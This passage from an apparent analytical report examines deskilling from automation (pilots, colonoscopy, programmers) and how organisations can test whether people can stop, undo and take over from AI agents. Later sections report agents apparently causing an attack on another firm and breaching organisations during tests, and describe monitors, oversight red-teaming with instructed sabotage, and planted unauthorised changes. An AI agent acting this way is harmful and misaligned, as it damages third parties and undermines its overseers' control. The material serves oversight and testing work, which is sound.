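Casner and colleagues tested each pilot only once, so they could not measure how much skill anyone had lost. An older experiment that they describe, by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971), did measure loss by training pilots to proficiency, stopping them flying for four months and testing them again. Hand-eye skills lasted well if the pilots had learned them thoroughly, but skills such as recalling procedures and keeping track of position deteriorated significantly. Together, the two studies make it likely that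 the 747 pilots had forgotten how to do some of the thinking. An airline that checked only whether its pilots could hold a course and altitude would miss most of this loss.

Watching the automation closely might preserve some of the skill. Pilots who reported more thoughts unrelated to the flight made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and triggered more stall warnings (0.76). But pilots who find it hard to concentrate might perform worse anyway, and 16 people are too few to separate the two explanations.

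### Colonoscopy before and after AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and AI can help by marking suspicious areas on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021 and then switched it on or off according to the date. The 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 colonoscopies in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4 per cent of the 648 they performed with it off in the three months after. The fall of 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex.

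The main objection is that other things changed between the two periods. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity for patients on their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the first. Doctors may have spent less time on each one, but the study had no data on inspection time. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds seasonal variation and longer-term trends as possible explanations. The largest falls came at the two centres with the highest initial rates, and Budzyń and colleagues accept that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency for unusually high figures to be followed by more ordinary ones.

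The results with AI switched on are another reason for doubt. In the second period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of colonoscopies, a lower rate than without it a few months earlier. In a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials, AI raised the detection rate by about 8 percentage points. If it helped in Poland too, something else, such as the mix of patients or the pace of work, probably lowered detection both with and without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that AI looks so helpful in trials partly because doctors exposed to it do worse when it is off. Data from similar centres that had not introduced AI could have shown which explanation was right.

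Two other studies found no decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after it was removed. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of colonoscopies before they had AI and 27.2 per cent after it was removed. Given the confidence interval, the rate could have fallen by about 5 points, nearly as much as in Poland.

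The rate among the seven less experienced doctors rose from 31.9 to 36.3 per cent, but this is weak evidence of learning. The three with the lowest initial rates performed only 56 of the group's 476 colonoscopies in the last phase, which raised the average. An analysis that allowed for differences between doctors found almost no change.

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) studied a Japanese hospital that had installed AI in half its colonoscopy rooms. Adenoma detection in procedures without AI did not decline between 2021 and 2023.

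These studies do not establish that a few months of AI use make experienced doctors worse at colonoscopy. Yuichi Mori, who worked on the Polish and Norwegian studies, told Scientific American that more research was needed to confirm the effect. The studies also tested something easier than a takeover, because a doctor who starts a colonoscopy with the AI off does not have to notice that it has failed.

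### Skills that never form

A newcomer who learns the job with automation may never acquire the skill that an experienced colleague is losing. Bainbridge's argument about practice applies to both, but the newcomer may need to learn the skill for the first time rather than refresh it.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a Python library that none of them had used. Half, chosen at random, could ask an AI assistant for help. That half did not finish the tasks significantly faster, and they scored about 4 points lower on a 27-point quiz taken afterwards without AI. Shen and Tamkin put the gap at 17 per cent.

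The gap was largest for questions about finding faults in code, the skill that someone taking over from a machine is most likely to need. The programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them on their own, which probably taught them this skill.

Quiz scores also varied with how people used the assistant. The four who had it write all the code averaged 39 per cent, while the seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65 per cent. Two who had it write the code and then questioned it about the result averaged 86 per cent. These groups are tiny and the programmers chose their own approach, so the higher scores may be due more to differences between the programmers than to how they used the assistant.

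*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) has a similar limitation. People solved logic puzzles without AI, then with AI available on request, then without it again. Those who had asked for help did worse in the last phase, but they may have asked because they were already finding the puzzles harder.

Shen and Tamkin gave their quiz immediately, so they could not tell whether AI also makes people forget faster. Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, tested 55 computing students straight after three programming tasks and again 48 hours later. Students with ChatGPT scored 89 per cent on the tasks, and students with only a web search scored 69 per cent. When asked about the tasks and their own code, the ChatGPT group scored 41 per cent straight afterwards and 39 per cent after 48 hours, while the web search group scored 53 and 52 per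 cent. Both groups forgot at about the same rate, so the difference arose while they were working.

Some questions were about details of the submitted code, which students had less reason to remember if they had not written it. The result is therefore better evidence about how well students knew that code than about their programming ability. An earlier study of beginners, which Bergh and Vassar cite, found that AI help made no significant difference to retention, either immediately or a week later.

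### Telling loss from failure to learn

A low score on a single test does not show whether a person has lost a skill or never had it. Repeated tests can separate the two:

| Measurement without automation | The skill has faded | The skill never formed |
|---|---|---|
| Test at the end of training | Good score | Poor score |
| Same test some months later | Score has fallen | Score is still poor |
| Short refresher session | Large improvement | Little improvement |
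| Comparison of staff by year of training | Scores fall with time since last practice | People trained after the automation arrived start lower |

Regular practice helps people who once had the skill, but newcomers first need to work manually for long enough to learn it. An exam without AI could show who has learned it. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of a programming contest site from 2018 to 2025. Its results are consistent with AI-free contests admitting people who combine AI with practice and excluding those who use it instead of practicing.

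Ordinary performance records are little help because they measure what people produce with the automation running. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) similarly argues that the data companies collect as they adopt AI reveal far more about how people use existing skills than about how they develop new ones.

Even a test without AI can give misleading results. In the first pilot of the Anthropic experiment, 35 per cent of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and the researchers later used screen recordings to check. People may also do badly because they have suddenly lost a tool they were using. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) describes an experiment on fractions that controlled for this. The comparison group had a sidebar showing solutions they had already seen, and it disappeared at the same moment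 as the other group's AI assistant.

### Working out a practice interval

If a skill fades quickly at first and then more slowly, a simple curve for the share of takeovers that succeed is

R(t) = c + (R₀ − c) · e^(−kt)

where R₀ is the success rate straight after practice, c is the rate that people eventually settle at without any practice, and k sets how fast they get there. The gap between R₀ and c halves every 0.69/k months. If the lowest acceptable success rate is R_min, people must practise again after

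t = (1/k) · ln[(R₀ − c)/(R_min − c)]

Suppose nurses succeed in 98 per cent of takeovers after practice and would eventually fall to 60 per cent, with the gap halving every 12 months. To stay above 95 per cent, they must practise about every six weeks. Changing one invented number at a time gives:

| Case | After practice | Without practice | Gap halves every | Practice needed every |
|---|---|---|---|---|
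| Starting case | 98% | 60% | 12 months | 1.4 months |
| Slower forgetting | 98% | 60% | 24 months | 2.8 months |
| Better initial training | 99.5% | 60% | 12 months | 2.1 months |
| More durable skill | 98% | 90% | 12 months | 8.1 months |

The interval is much shorter than the 12 months because the hospital can tolerate only a small part of the possible loss. If the hospital required 99 per cent, no interval would be short enough, since these nurses start at 98.

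An interval based on the average curve is also too long for people who forget faster than average. A nurse whose gap halves every six months would fall below 95 per cent after about three weeks.

To fit the curve, a hospital would need takeover results from right after practice and from at least three later dates, such as one, four and twelve months afterwards. Two dates are not enough, because the curve has three unknowns. The hospital should test each nurse at only one of the later dates, chosen at random, because every test is also practice. It would also have to record any manual work the nurses did in between.

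Timing takeovers reveals a decline much sooner than counting failures does. In the driving example with 10 seconds available, if the median takeover time rises from 3 seconds to 4, the failure rate rises from 0.8 to about 3 per cent. An experimenter would need almost 500 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the rise in failures, but about 50 to detect the slower takeovers.

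No study described here provides enough data to fit the curve. Mengelkoch and colleagues tested at four months, and their results show that some thinking skills need practice more often than that, but not how much more often. According to Casner and colleagues, US rules let pilots go almost two years without flying before flying by sight without passengers, but only six months before flying on instruments. Those limits reflect the same difference between skills, but nobody derived them from a takeover deadline. By contrast, Boet and colleagues reported in 2011 that complex procedural skills lasted at least a year after a single simulator session.

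What people practise matters as well as how often. Eleven of the 16 pilots at least sometimes flew with the autopilot off but the steering display on, which Casner and colleagues thought was probably not enough to keep their instrument scanning sharp. Seven had at least sometimes practised puzzling instrument faults in their airline's regular training, but they handled the simulated faults no better than the rest, possibly because airlines rehearse a few familiar failures. Pilots would then learn those responses but not how to diagnose a new fault.

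### Running an organisation without the machine

Tests of individuals cannot show whether an organisation has enough skilled people, or whether they still have the equipment they need. One AI safety proposal is that an institution should show it can run for 72 hours without AI, under stress and within agreed error limits. It would set out beforehand what triggers the switch to manual work and who can order it. During the drill, it would measure how long staff took to get the process under control and how many errors they made. In the proposal's imaginary chemical plant, for example, the process might have to be stable within 30 minutes. Both time limits are suggestions.

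A short drill can miss a staff shortage, because manual work needs more people. Suppose a ward needs six nurses per eight-hour shift to run its pumps by hand, and each nurse works one shift a day. The ward then needs 18 nurses a day who can set the rates by hand. If only 12 of its 20 nurses can, it has nobody for the third shift. A drill held during a single day shift would need only six of them, so the ward would pass. A short drill can also rely on work the AI did the day before, such as a staff rota or a list of drug orders.

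The colonoscopy centres in Poland came close to running a continuous drill. On scheduled days, doctors treated real patients without AI, and the centres recorded the results. A hospital could do the same to get regular measurements and give its staff regular practice, but only with tools it can switch off without putting patients at risk.

Real failures can be harder than anything people have rehearsed. The pilots of flight 447 had practised a simpler version of the fault they faced, and Waymo's remote staff had coped with smaller power cuts before the one in San Francisco.

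Planning a drill makes it easier still, because staff who know the date can revise the procedures and managers can put their best people on duty. Choosing the date and shift at random from a three-month window would limit this preparation, but staff would still be told that the AI was off, so the drill could not show whether anyone would notice a silent failure. The organiser must also switch the AI back on before anyone comes to harm, so the most dangerous part of a takeover still has to be tested in a simulator.

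A hospital running a drill alone can borrow nurses from other hospitals or send patients to them. If these hospitals all depend on the same AI supplier, a real outage could affect them at once and remove that help, and only a joint drill would reveal the shortage.

Passing one drill is also weak evidence. By the calculation used for individual takeovers, one success rules out only failure rates above 95 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. The many separate takeovers within those 72 hours are more informative, if someone records how long each took and whether it reached the safe condition.

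## Measuring takeover of AI agents

A drill that switches off an organisation's AI begins with a clean stop, but a real failure may not. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to pursue a goal through a long series of actions, such as reading files, running commands and editing code, with little human direction. If it goes wrong partway through a job, a person may have to stop it, undo what it has done, and continue the work by hand.

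Suppose an agent is moving a shop's customer records to a new database. It has converted 600,000 of a million records when an engineer notices that it has been merging customers who share a name. The engineer can stop it with one command. Undoing the damage is harder, because the shop has been taking orders through the new database all morning, and restoring last night's backup would delete them. Emails have also gone to the wrong customers and can't be unsent. To finish the job, the engineer would have to convert the other 400,000 records using rules that the agent worked out and no person has read.

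This company would pass any test of its stop button. Whether it could do the rest depends on other things:

| Takeover | What the person needs | When it has succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping the agent | A working control and permission to use it | The agent, and anything it started, takes no further action |
| Undoing its work | A complete record of its actions and a way to reverse each one | The system is back in a known good state |
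| Carrying on by hand | An understanding of the work so far, and the skill, time and access to continue it | The job meets its requirements before the deadline |

Even stopping an agent can be complicated. Agents can start other agents, as they do in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), so the stop has to reach all of them. A stopped car is usually in a minimal-risk state, but a database left 60 per cent converted may be worse than one the agent had finished converting or never touched.

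### What a person still knows

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code. On average, people made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counted as finished, but only 20 per cent of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. An AI model classified the decisions, so the figures are approximate, but they suggest that a typical user understands the program's purpose much better than how it works.

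An organisation can hand over planning, writing, testing, reviewing and monitoring separately. Nobody has measured what people lose with each, so the table below is an inference from the earlier evidence on other kinds of automation:

| Function the agent performs | What a person probably still knows | What the person may not know |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | The original request | Why the agent chose this approach, and what it rejected |
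| Writing | The plan | Which part of the code does what |
| Testing | That the tests passed | Which cases the tests left out |
| Reviewing | That a change went in | What a careful reader would have objected to |
| Monitoring | What the alarms report | Faults that set off no alarm |

Each job an engineer hands to an agent removes another chance to learn how the code works. An engineer who lets an agent write the code can still learn by testing and reviewing it, but if agents do those jobs too, the engineer never has to read it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". That is one person's remark, but it fits the experiment in which programmers who learned a library with AI help did worst on questions about finding faults.

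Researchers' ability to take over from agents also depends on what their colleagues know. OpenAI reports that several teams used to hold office hours to help researchers with experiments that weren't working. Attendance fell in 2026 as agents took over the troubleshooting, and one team stopped holding the sessions. If the agents became unavailable, the people researchers used to ask for help might be out of practice too.

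### How often people step in

By default, Claude Code asks for approval before it changes a file or runs a command. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy found that new users turned on automatic approval for everything in about 20 per cent of sessions. Users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. Interruptions also rose with experience, from about 5 per cent of the agent's work steps to about 9 per cent.

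Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users stop checking each action in advance and instead interrupt when something looks wrong. This is plausible, since someone who approves every action can refuse a bad one and seldom needs to interrupt. But people who reach 750 sessions may have trusted the agent more from the start, and some may have tired of the default setting. An interruption also shows only that someone noticed something, and the interruption rate leaves out the bad actions that people let through.

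Approval is now partly automatic. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes a setting in which a classifier, a program that sorts actions into safe and potentially destructive, checks each action before it runs. The classifier may well catch more than an inattentive person would, but it also gives the person one less chance to see what the agent is doing.

OpenAI's figures come from longer jobs. Over six months, more than half of its agents' successful tasks in the 4-to-8-hour range needed at least one human intervention. The hours are estimates of how long each task would take a person, and an AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded. People were still steering much of this work, but an intervention can be as small as telling the agent to try again. Bodkin and colleagues also point out that the rate does not distinguish people who understood the code from people who reacted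 only to its output. A falling rate would also be ambiguous, because the agents might need less help or the people might be paying less attention.

The closest evidence on human takeover comes from the Claude Code sessions that ran into trouble, such as errors or failed tests. Experts reached verified success in 15 per cent of these sessions, compared with 4 per cent for novices doing similar work. Novices gave up without producing any code in 19 per cent of them, and everyone else in 5 to 7 per cent. Knowing the subject therefore seems to help people recover when a session goes wrong.

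The agent was still available in all of these sessions, though, so the users were redirecting it rather than replacing it. The comparison is also partly circular, because Claude rated each user's expertise from the same transcript, in part by whether the user corrected Claude.

### More code and less review

When programmers want to change a program, they usually submit a pull request, which a colleague reviews before merging the change. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company that set out in June 2025 to double its merged pull requests per engineer by using AI. Of the 802 developers in the data, 564 were active for at least three months, and their average rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. By comparing developers with their colleagues in the same months, the study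 attributed to AI an increase by a factor of about 1.46.

Total pull requests grew to 3.1 times their earlier number, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The company kept up mainly by automating reviews:

| Share of pull requests | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Automated review | 19% | 84% |
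| Merged | 91% | 85% |

If these shares and the growth in volume are measured from roughly the same starting point, then for every 100 pull requests the company had at the start, it later had 310. The number with a human comment rose from 39 to about 65, so reviewers were doing more work, but the number that no human reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although the share of pull requests that the company did not merge rose from 9 to 15 per cent. The share of reverts, which undo earlier changes, fell slightly. This is good evidence against a sudden large increase in obvious defects, because engineers would have noticed and undone them.

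The unchanged revert rate is much weaker evidence that quality held up, because it depends on how many changes are defective and how many of those defects are noticed. Suppose 2 per cent of changes are defective and engineers find and revert half of them, so the revert rate is 1 per cent. If the defect rate doubles to 4 per cent and engineers catch only a quarter, the revert rate is still 1 per cent, but the share of changes with an undiscovered defect has risen from 1 to 3 per cent. With twice as many changes, the company accumulates undiscovered defects six times as fast.

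Engineers can also repair a defect with a new change instead of reverting the old one. He et al. looked for such repairs and found that developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But the researchers did not know which files each change affected, so they could not tell whether a fix repaired the earlier change. Their measures also leave out service failures and code that will be hard to maintain.

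A revert shows that someone could undo a change, which is usually easy in software because the version history keeps the old code. An engineer can do that without understanding the change. Nobody at the company had to show they could write a replacement by hand, so the flat revert rate doesn't indicate whether the engineers could take over the agents' work.

Evidence from open-source software is mixed. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests that people made with AI closed without explicit review. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the typical project merged almost nothing from either people or agents without review. The second study calculated the rate of unreviewed merges separately for each project, so a few very busy projects could skip most reviews without changing its result. This may explain part of the disagreement.

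Among projects that skipped reviews, the no-review rate for agents' pull requests was 69 per cent when they changed tests and 25 per cent when they fixed bugs. For people's pull requests, it was between 8 and 14 per cent for every type of change. Maintainers probably regard tests as low-risk, but someone who repairs the program by hand will rely on those tests to check whether the repair worked.

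Review speed is a poor guide to how well the reviewer understood the code. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), agents' pull requests merged faster than people's on average, but those from four of the five agents received more comments. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI-written changes took about 20 per cent longer to merge after the first human review.

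### Scales of autonomy

Several scales rank how much work AI does. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, presents one in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). The paper divides AI research into more than sixty tasks and rates AI's role in each from 0 to 5. At level 3, the AI "collaborates", doing large parts of the task under close direction. At level 4 it "leads", completing most of the task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result. At level 5 it needs little or no human involvement. Epoch AI calls its ratings quite subjective.

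Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, has published a scale that ranks how a whole organisation works. As Bodkin and colleagues describe it, people at step 3 intervene only when something unusual happens, and at step 4 Claude starts most of the agents itself. Cherny placed Anthropic at step 3 and moving towards step 4. An organisation at step 3 could still have individual tasks at several of Epoch AI's levels, so we can't convert either rating into the other. Sheridan and Verplank's older scale instead ranks the machine's authority over a single decision.

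Anthropic used Epoch AI's levels to build an index of how far AI has automated its own research. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February, and more than 90 per cent was at level 3 or above. None of it had reached level 5. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work from internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledged the risk of having AI evaluate AI's work and that there is no standard method.

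Even a perfectly accurate index would not measure people's ability to take over. Suppose two teams each have an agent that leads the same task. One team reads every change and could finish the job by hand in a day, while the other approves changes it does not understand. Both teams are at level 4 because, as Bodkin and colleagues note, people can supervise and approve work without understanding it. The index is still useful for judging when a takeover test is out of date. For example, a test from February 2026 would have been run when Claude led almost none of the company's work.

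### How long a wrong action goes unnoticed

Nobody can take over from an agent until someone discovers the problem, so the measured takeover time should include the time before discovery. An agent's log records an unauthorised action as it happens, and a tester should start timing at that moment, even if nobody reads the log for a week.

The delay barely affects how long it takes to stop the agent, but it greatly affects how long it takes to undo the damage. If an agent takes r actions a minute, goes unnoticed for D minutes, and each action takes c minutes to check, someone has rDc minutes of checking to do before the repairs are complete. With two actions a minute and 30 seconds to check each one:

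| Discovered after | Actions to check | Checking time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 120 | 1 hour |
| 1 day | 2,880 | 24 hours |
| 1 week | 20,160 | 168 hours, or 21 eight-hour working days |

Software can narrow the search, but the true workload could be larger, because other people and agents may have built on the bad actions.

In 2026 some delays in discovering what agents had done were long. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes a July case in which OpenAI took about a week after an attack on another firm to discover that its own agents were probably responsible. The other firm had already disclosed the attack by then. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that on 30 July Anthropic disclosed breaches from tests going back to April. Anthropic may have discovered the breaches well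 before disclosing them, so the delay in discovery may have been much shorter than those three or four months. But reported cases also leave out anything nobody has discovered yet, which makes the typical delay look shorter than it is.

Most monitoring is now automatic. Mint reports that every action by an agent on Anthropic's most-used internal platform passes through a monitor before it runs. In August 2026 the monitor checked more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000. A second system checks records of the agents' work afterwards and flags about 100,000 a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a person. Business Today reports that this system flags one or two records in 1,000, which implies a total of 50 to 100 million records a week. A person therefore sees about one record in every one or two million through this system.

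That may be a sensible use of people's time, but these figures cannot show how much the monitors miss. A monitor that caught every bad action and one that caught half could both block one decision in 47,000, if the second faced twice as many bad actions. To find out, a tester has to plant bad actions and measure how long they go undetected. Bodkin and colleagues describe one such test, oversight red-teaming, proposed by Chan and colleagues (2026). An organisation tells an AI system to sabotage research and checks whether its normal oversight catches the sabotage.

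### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, reproduce the text. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
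- stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

The last item covers stopping well because it specifies the state the system must reach. The power to reverse an output covers part of undoing, but reversing a decision to reject a job applicant is much simpler than reversing a week of an agent's actions. The article does not expressly require anyone to be able to continue the work by hand.

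These duties apply only to high-risk systems, which include some of those used in hiring, credit scoring, education and medicine. An agent that writes ordinary business software would probably fall outside them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment moved the start of these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

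When Langer and colleagues wrote in April 2025, there was no agreed test of compliance with Article 14, and standards bodies were still drafting one. In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues still described the amount of understanding the article requires as not well specified. Langer and colleagues expect tests to fall somewhere between a checklist and an experiment. A checklist could confirm that a stop button exists and that staff have been trained. An experiment would measure whether overseers spot and correct a system's errors while watching it for a set time. Langer and colleagues favour combining the two, because the checklist may miss ineffective oversight, and the experiment is expensive and its results may not apply to other workplaces.

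### Building a takeover test

Bodkin and colleagues' comprehension audit is a more detailed published method for testing what people understand. An auditor picks a piece of work, such as a new component or an experiment, and questions the team responsible for it in a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes. The team gets too little notice to learn what it did not already know. Team members may use AI to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or produce answers. At least one of them must be able to explain each important aspect of the design, the code's behaviour and the process behind it. Nobody has to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since the whole field lacks that knowledge. If the team fails, the company pauses any release that depends on the work until the team has learned what it did not understand.

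Bodkin and colleagues calculate that if a quarter of a company's work would fail an audit, 17 random audits have a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one failure. A few audits can therefore detect widespread ignorance, but showing that understanding is good takes many more. By the calculation used earlier for takeovers, 17 passes in a row rule out only failure rates above 16 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence.

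An audit also differs from a takeover in two ways. The team answers together, while a failure at three in the morning may fall to one engineer, and the team has only to explain the work, not to continue it. The following test adds a planted fault and a deadline. The numbers are invented:

A company's agent maintains the software that handles customer payments. A tester runs the agent on a copy of the system, with made-up customers, and connects the copy's alerts to the screens that staff normally watch. The tester then tells the agent to make one unauthorised change partway through a job. The engineer on call does not know that a test is under way. All time limits run from the unauthorised change. The engineer must stop every agent involved within 30 minutes and return the system to a known good state within four hours. The engineer must then finish the agent's job by hand within two working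 days, without AI, and the result must pass checks that the agent did not write. If the engineer has not noticed the change after 30 minutes, the tester records a failure to stop and tells the engineer about the change so that the test can continue. The company reports separate failure rates for stopping the agents, restoring the system and finishing the job. Afterwards, an auditor questions the team that approved the agent's earlier work.

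As in other surprise tests, each engineer provides only one result, so 20 successes would rule out only failure rates above 14 per cent. The company could also run announced tests of whether engineers can undo the agent's work and carry on with the task themselves, because surprise matters less there.

The parts of this test come from published proposals and experiments, but combining them relies on several untested assumptions. One is that a planted change resembles the changes an agent would make by itself. An agent following a tester's instructions may be easier to catch than one that has drifted from its task over thousands of small steps, or harder to catch if the tester tells it to hide the change.

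The test also assumes that a copy of the system behaves like the real one. A copy has no real customers who receive emails or place new orders, so it will probably make undoing an agent's actions look easier than it is. Comparing repairs on the copy with records of past repairs on the real system would give some idea of the difference.

Banning AI from the last part of the test assumes that a company could not switch to another agent. If it could switch to one without the same fault, the test would be too strict. Working by hand would be the right condition to test if both agents ran on the same model or the company had lost its connection to the supplier.

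A company that replaced takeover tests with cheaper audits would be assuming that people who can explain a program can also finish it under time pressure. It could check this by running both on the same teams. If teams that passed the audit still failed to carry on the work, the company would need to give its engineers regular practice at writing the code as well as better explanations of it.

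## Choosing a level of automation from the results

Suppose a hospital has finished the trial of four pumps, with a limit of 5 per cent on failed takeovers. The pump that warns of falling blood pressure passed. The pump that also recommends an infusion rate did not, although it makes routine work easier. The hospital now has four options:

- **Stay below the unsafe level.** It buys the pump that warns, and nurses keep choosing the rates.
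- **Automate the whole task and stop relying on the nurse.** The pump then needs its own minimal-risk state, which is harder to find than it is for a car. Stopping the drug could kill the patient, so the pump would need an independent backup that carries on the infusion.
- **Shorten the time needed**, for example with a better display or more practice.
- **Lengthen the time available**, for example with an earlier alarm.

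The last two options, reducing the time needed and extending the time available, are interchangeable in the time calculation because only the ratio of the two times matters. In the driving example, cutting the median time needed from 5 seconds to 4 reduces failures from 8 to 3 per cent. Extending the time available from 10 seconds to 12.5 does the same, provided drivers do not respond more slowly because they have more time. Either change also creates a new system, which the hospital has to test again.

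### The cliff-edge principle

Young and Stanton (2023) argue in *To automate or not to automate* that designers should hold automation back until it can do the whole task with perfect reliability, then go straight to full automation. They call this the cliff-edge principle. The "cliff" is the single drop in human involvement, not a level at which people's ability to take over collapses.

Their reason is that out-of-the-loop problems arise at intermediate levels of automation, where a machine does most of a task and a person waits to take over if it fails. Young and Stanton make an exception for automating a small part of a task that needs little conscious thought or exceeds human ability, such as stability control in a car.

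Until full automation is possible, they would use the same sensors to inform the person. Adaptive cruise control, for example, adjusts a car's speed to keep its distance from the vehicle ahead. The same equipment could instead show the driver how fast the gap is closing and leave the braking to the driver. This fits the evidence that people recover better when a machine only analyses information, although drivers may take more risks when they have better information.

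Taken literally, the principle would always rule out full automation, because no machine is perfectly reliable. It would be more workable to require that the machine reach a minimal-risk state often enough to meet a stated limit. The principle also rules out every middle level without any test of whether people can take over safely at that level. It is a sensible default for a designer who has no takeover results, but if a hospital has tested its warning pump and found it safe, those results are better evidence than a general rule.

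### When worse takeovers still mean less harm

Holding automation back also leads to deaths if the automation would have prevented more accidents than it caused. Young and Stanton cite a model by Kalra and Groves in which automated vehicles only slightly safer than human drivers save hundreds of thousands of lives over 15 to 30 years. Young and Stanton question whether such estimates account for the problems people have with automation.

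*Shared control versus traded control in driving* (De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) sets out both sides as a debate. In traded control, either the person or the machine does the task at any given moment, while in shared control both do it at once. With haptic shared control, for example, the driver feels the machine's steering as a force on the wheel and can push against it.

De Winter argues for traded control, using a simulator experiment on emergency steering by Bhardwaj and colleagues. When the automation worked, it always avoided a pedestrian. When the experimenters made it fail, it could steer into oncoming traffic, and the driver could not correct it because the steering wheel was disconnected. De Winter assumed that it would work in 99 per cent of emergencies and steer into traffic in the rest:

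| Who steers in the emergency | Expected collisions per 1,000 emergencies |
|---|---|
| Automation alone | 10 |
| Driver and automation, strong guidance | 55 |
| Driver and automation, weak guidance | 228 |

Automation alone does best, even though nobody can take over from it. De Winter calculates that even if automation alone steered wrongly in a quarter of emergencies, it would still cause fewer collisions than shared control.

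The comparison leaves out cases where the system wrongly detects an emergency. These false activations could outweigh the benefit, because a car spends almost all its time in ordinary driving. Abbink, who argues for shared control, also objects that emergency systems are a special case, because they act briefly, faster than a human can, and do not make drivers stop paying attention. The objection is fair if the question is how much everyday driving to automate. But the experiment does show that a poor takeover rate is not enough to choose a level of automation, because keeping humans involved can also fail.

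### Putting a price on failed takeovers

Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, proposed comparing expected costs, meaning each outcome's cost multiplied by its probability. They applied this to detecting failures, where the designer needs to know how often a fault is present, how often the person and the machine each miss a fault or raise a false alarm, and what each outcome costs.

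Suppose a person misses 10 per cent of faults and raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of the checks where nothing is wrong. A machine misses 2 per cent but raises a false alarm in 5 per cent. A missed fault costs $100,000 and a false alarm $200. The expected costs per check are:

| Fault present in | Person | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 check in 100 | $102 | $30 |
| 1 check in 1,000 | $12 | $12 |
| 1 check in 10,000 | $3 | $10 |

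The machine is better at catching faults, but if faults are rare, its false alarms cost more than the faults it catches.

The same reasoning applies to takeovers. Let r be the number of automation failures per hour, q the share of takeovers that fail, and C the cost of a failed takeover. The higher level of automation is worth having if its extra benefit per hour is more than

C × (r_high × q_high − r_low × q_low)

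Suppose both levels fail once in 10,000 hours, failed takeovers rise from 2 per cent at the lower level to 20 per cent at the higher one, and each costs $10 million. The threshold is

$10,000,000 × (0.20 − 0.02)/10,000 = $180 an hour

The benefit includes every improvement the higher level brings in normal operation, such as less staff time and fewer accidents. If the higher level failed only once in 100,000 hours, failed takeovers would cost $20 an hour at both levels, and any benefit would justify the higher one.

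### When the failure rate is uncertain

Often nobody knows how reliable a new machine is to within a factor of ten. With the same failure rate at both levels, the threshold moves in proportion:

| Automation fails once in | Benefit needed |
|---|---|
| 1,000 hours | $1,800 an hour |
| 10,000 hours | $180 an hour |
| 100,000 hours | $18 an hour |

If the higher level is worth $50 an hour, it is a good choice only in the last row. Using the middle estimate does not account for the uncertainty. If the three rates are equally likely, the average threshold is $666 an hour, nearly four times the middle figure, because the worst case contributes most of the expected cost.

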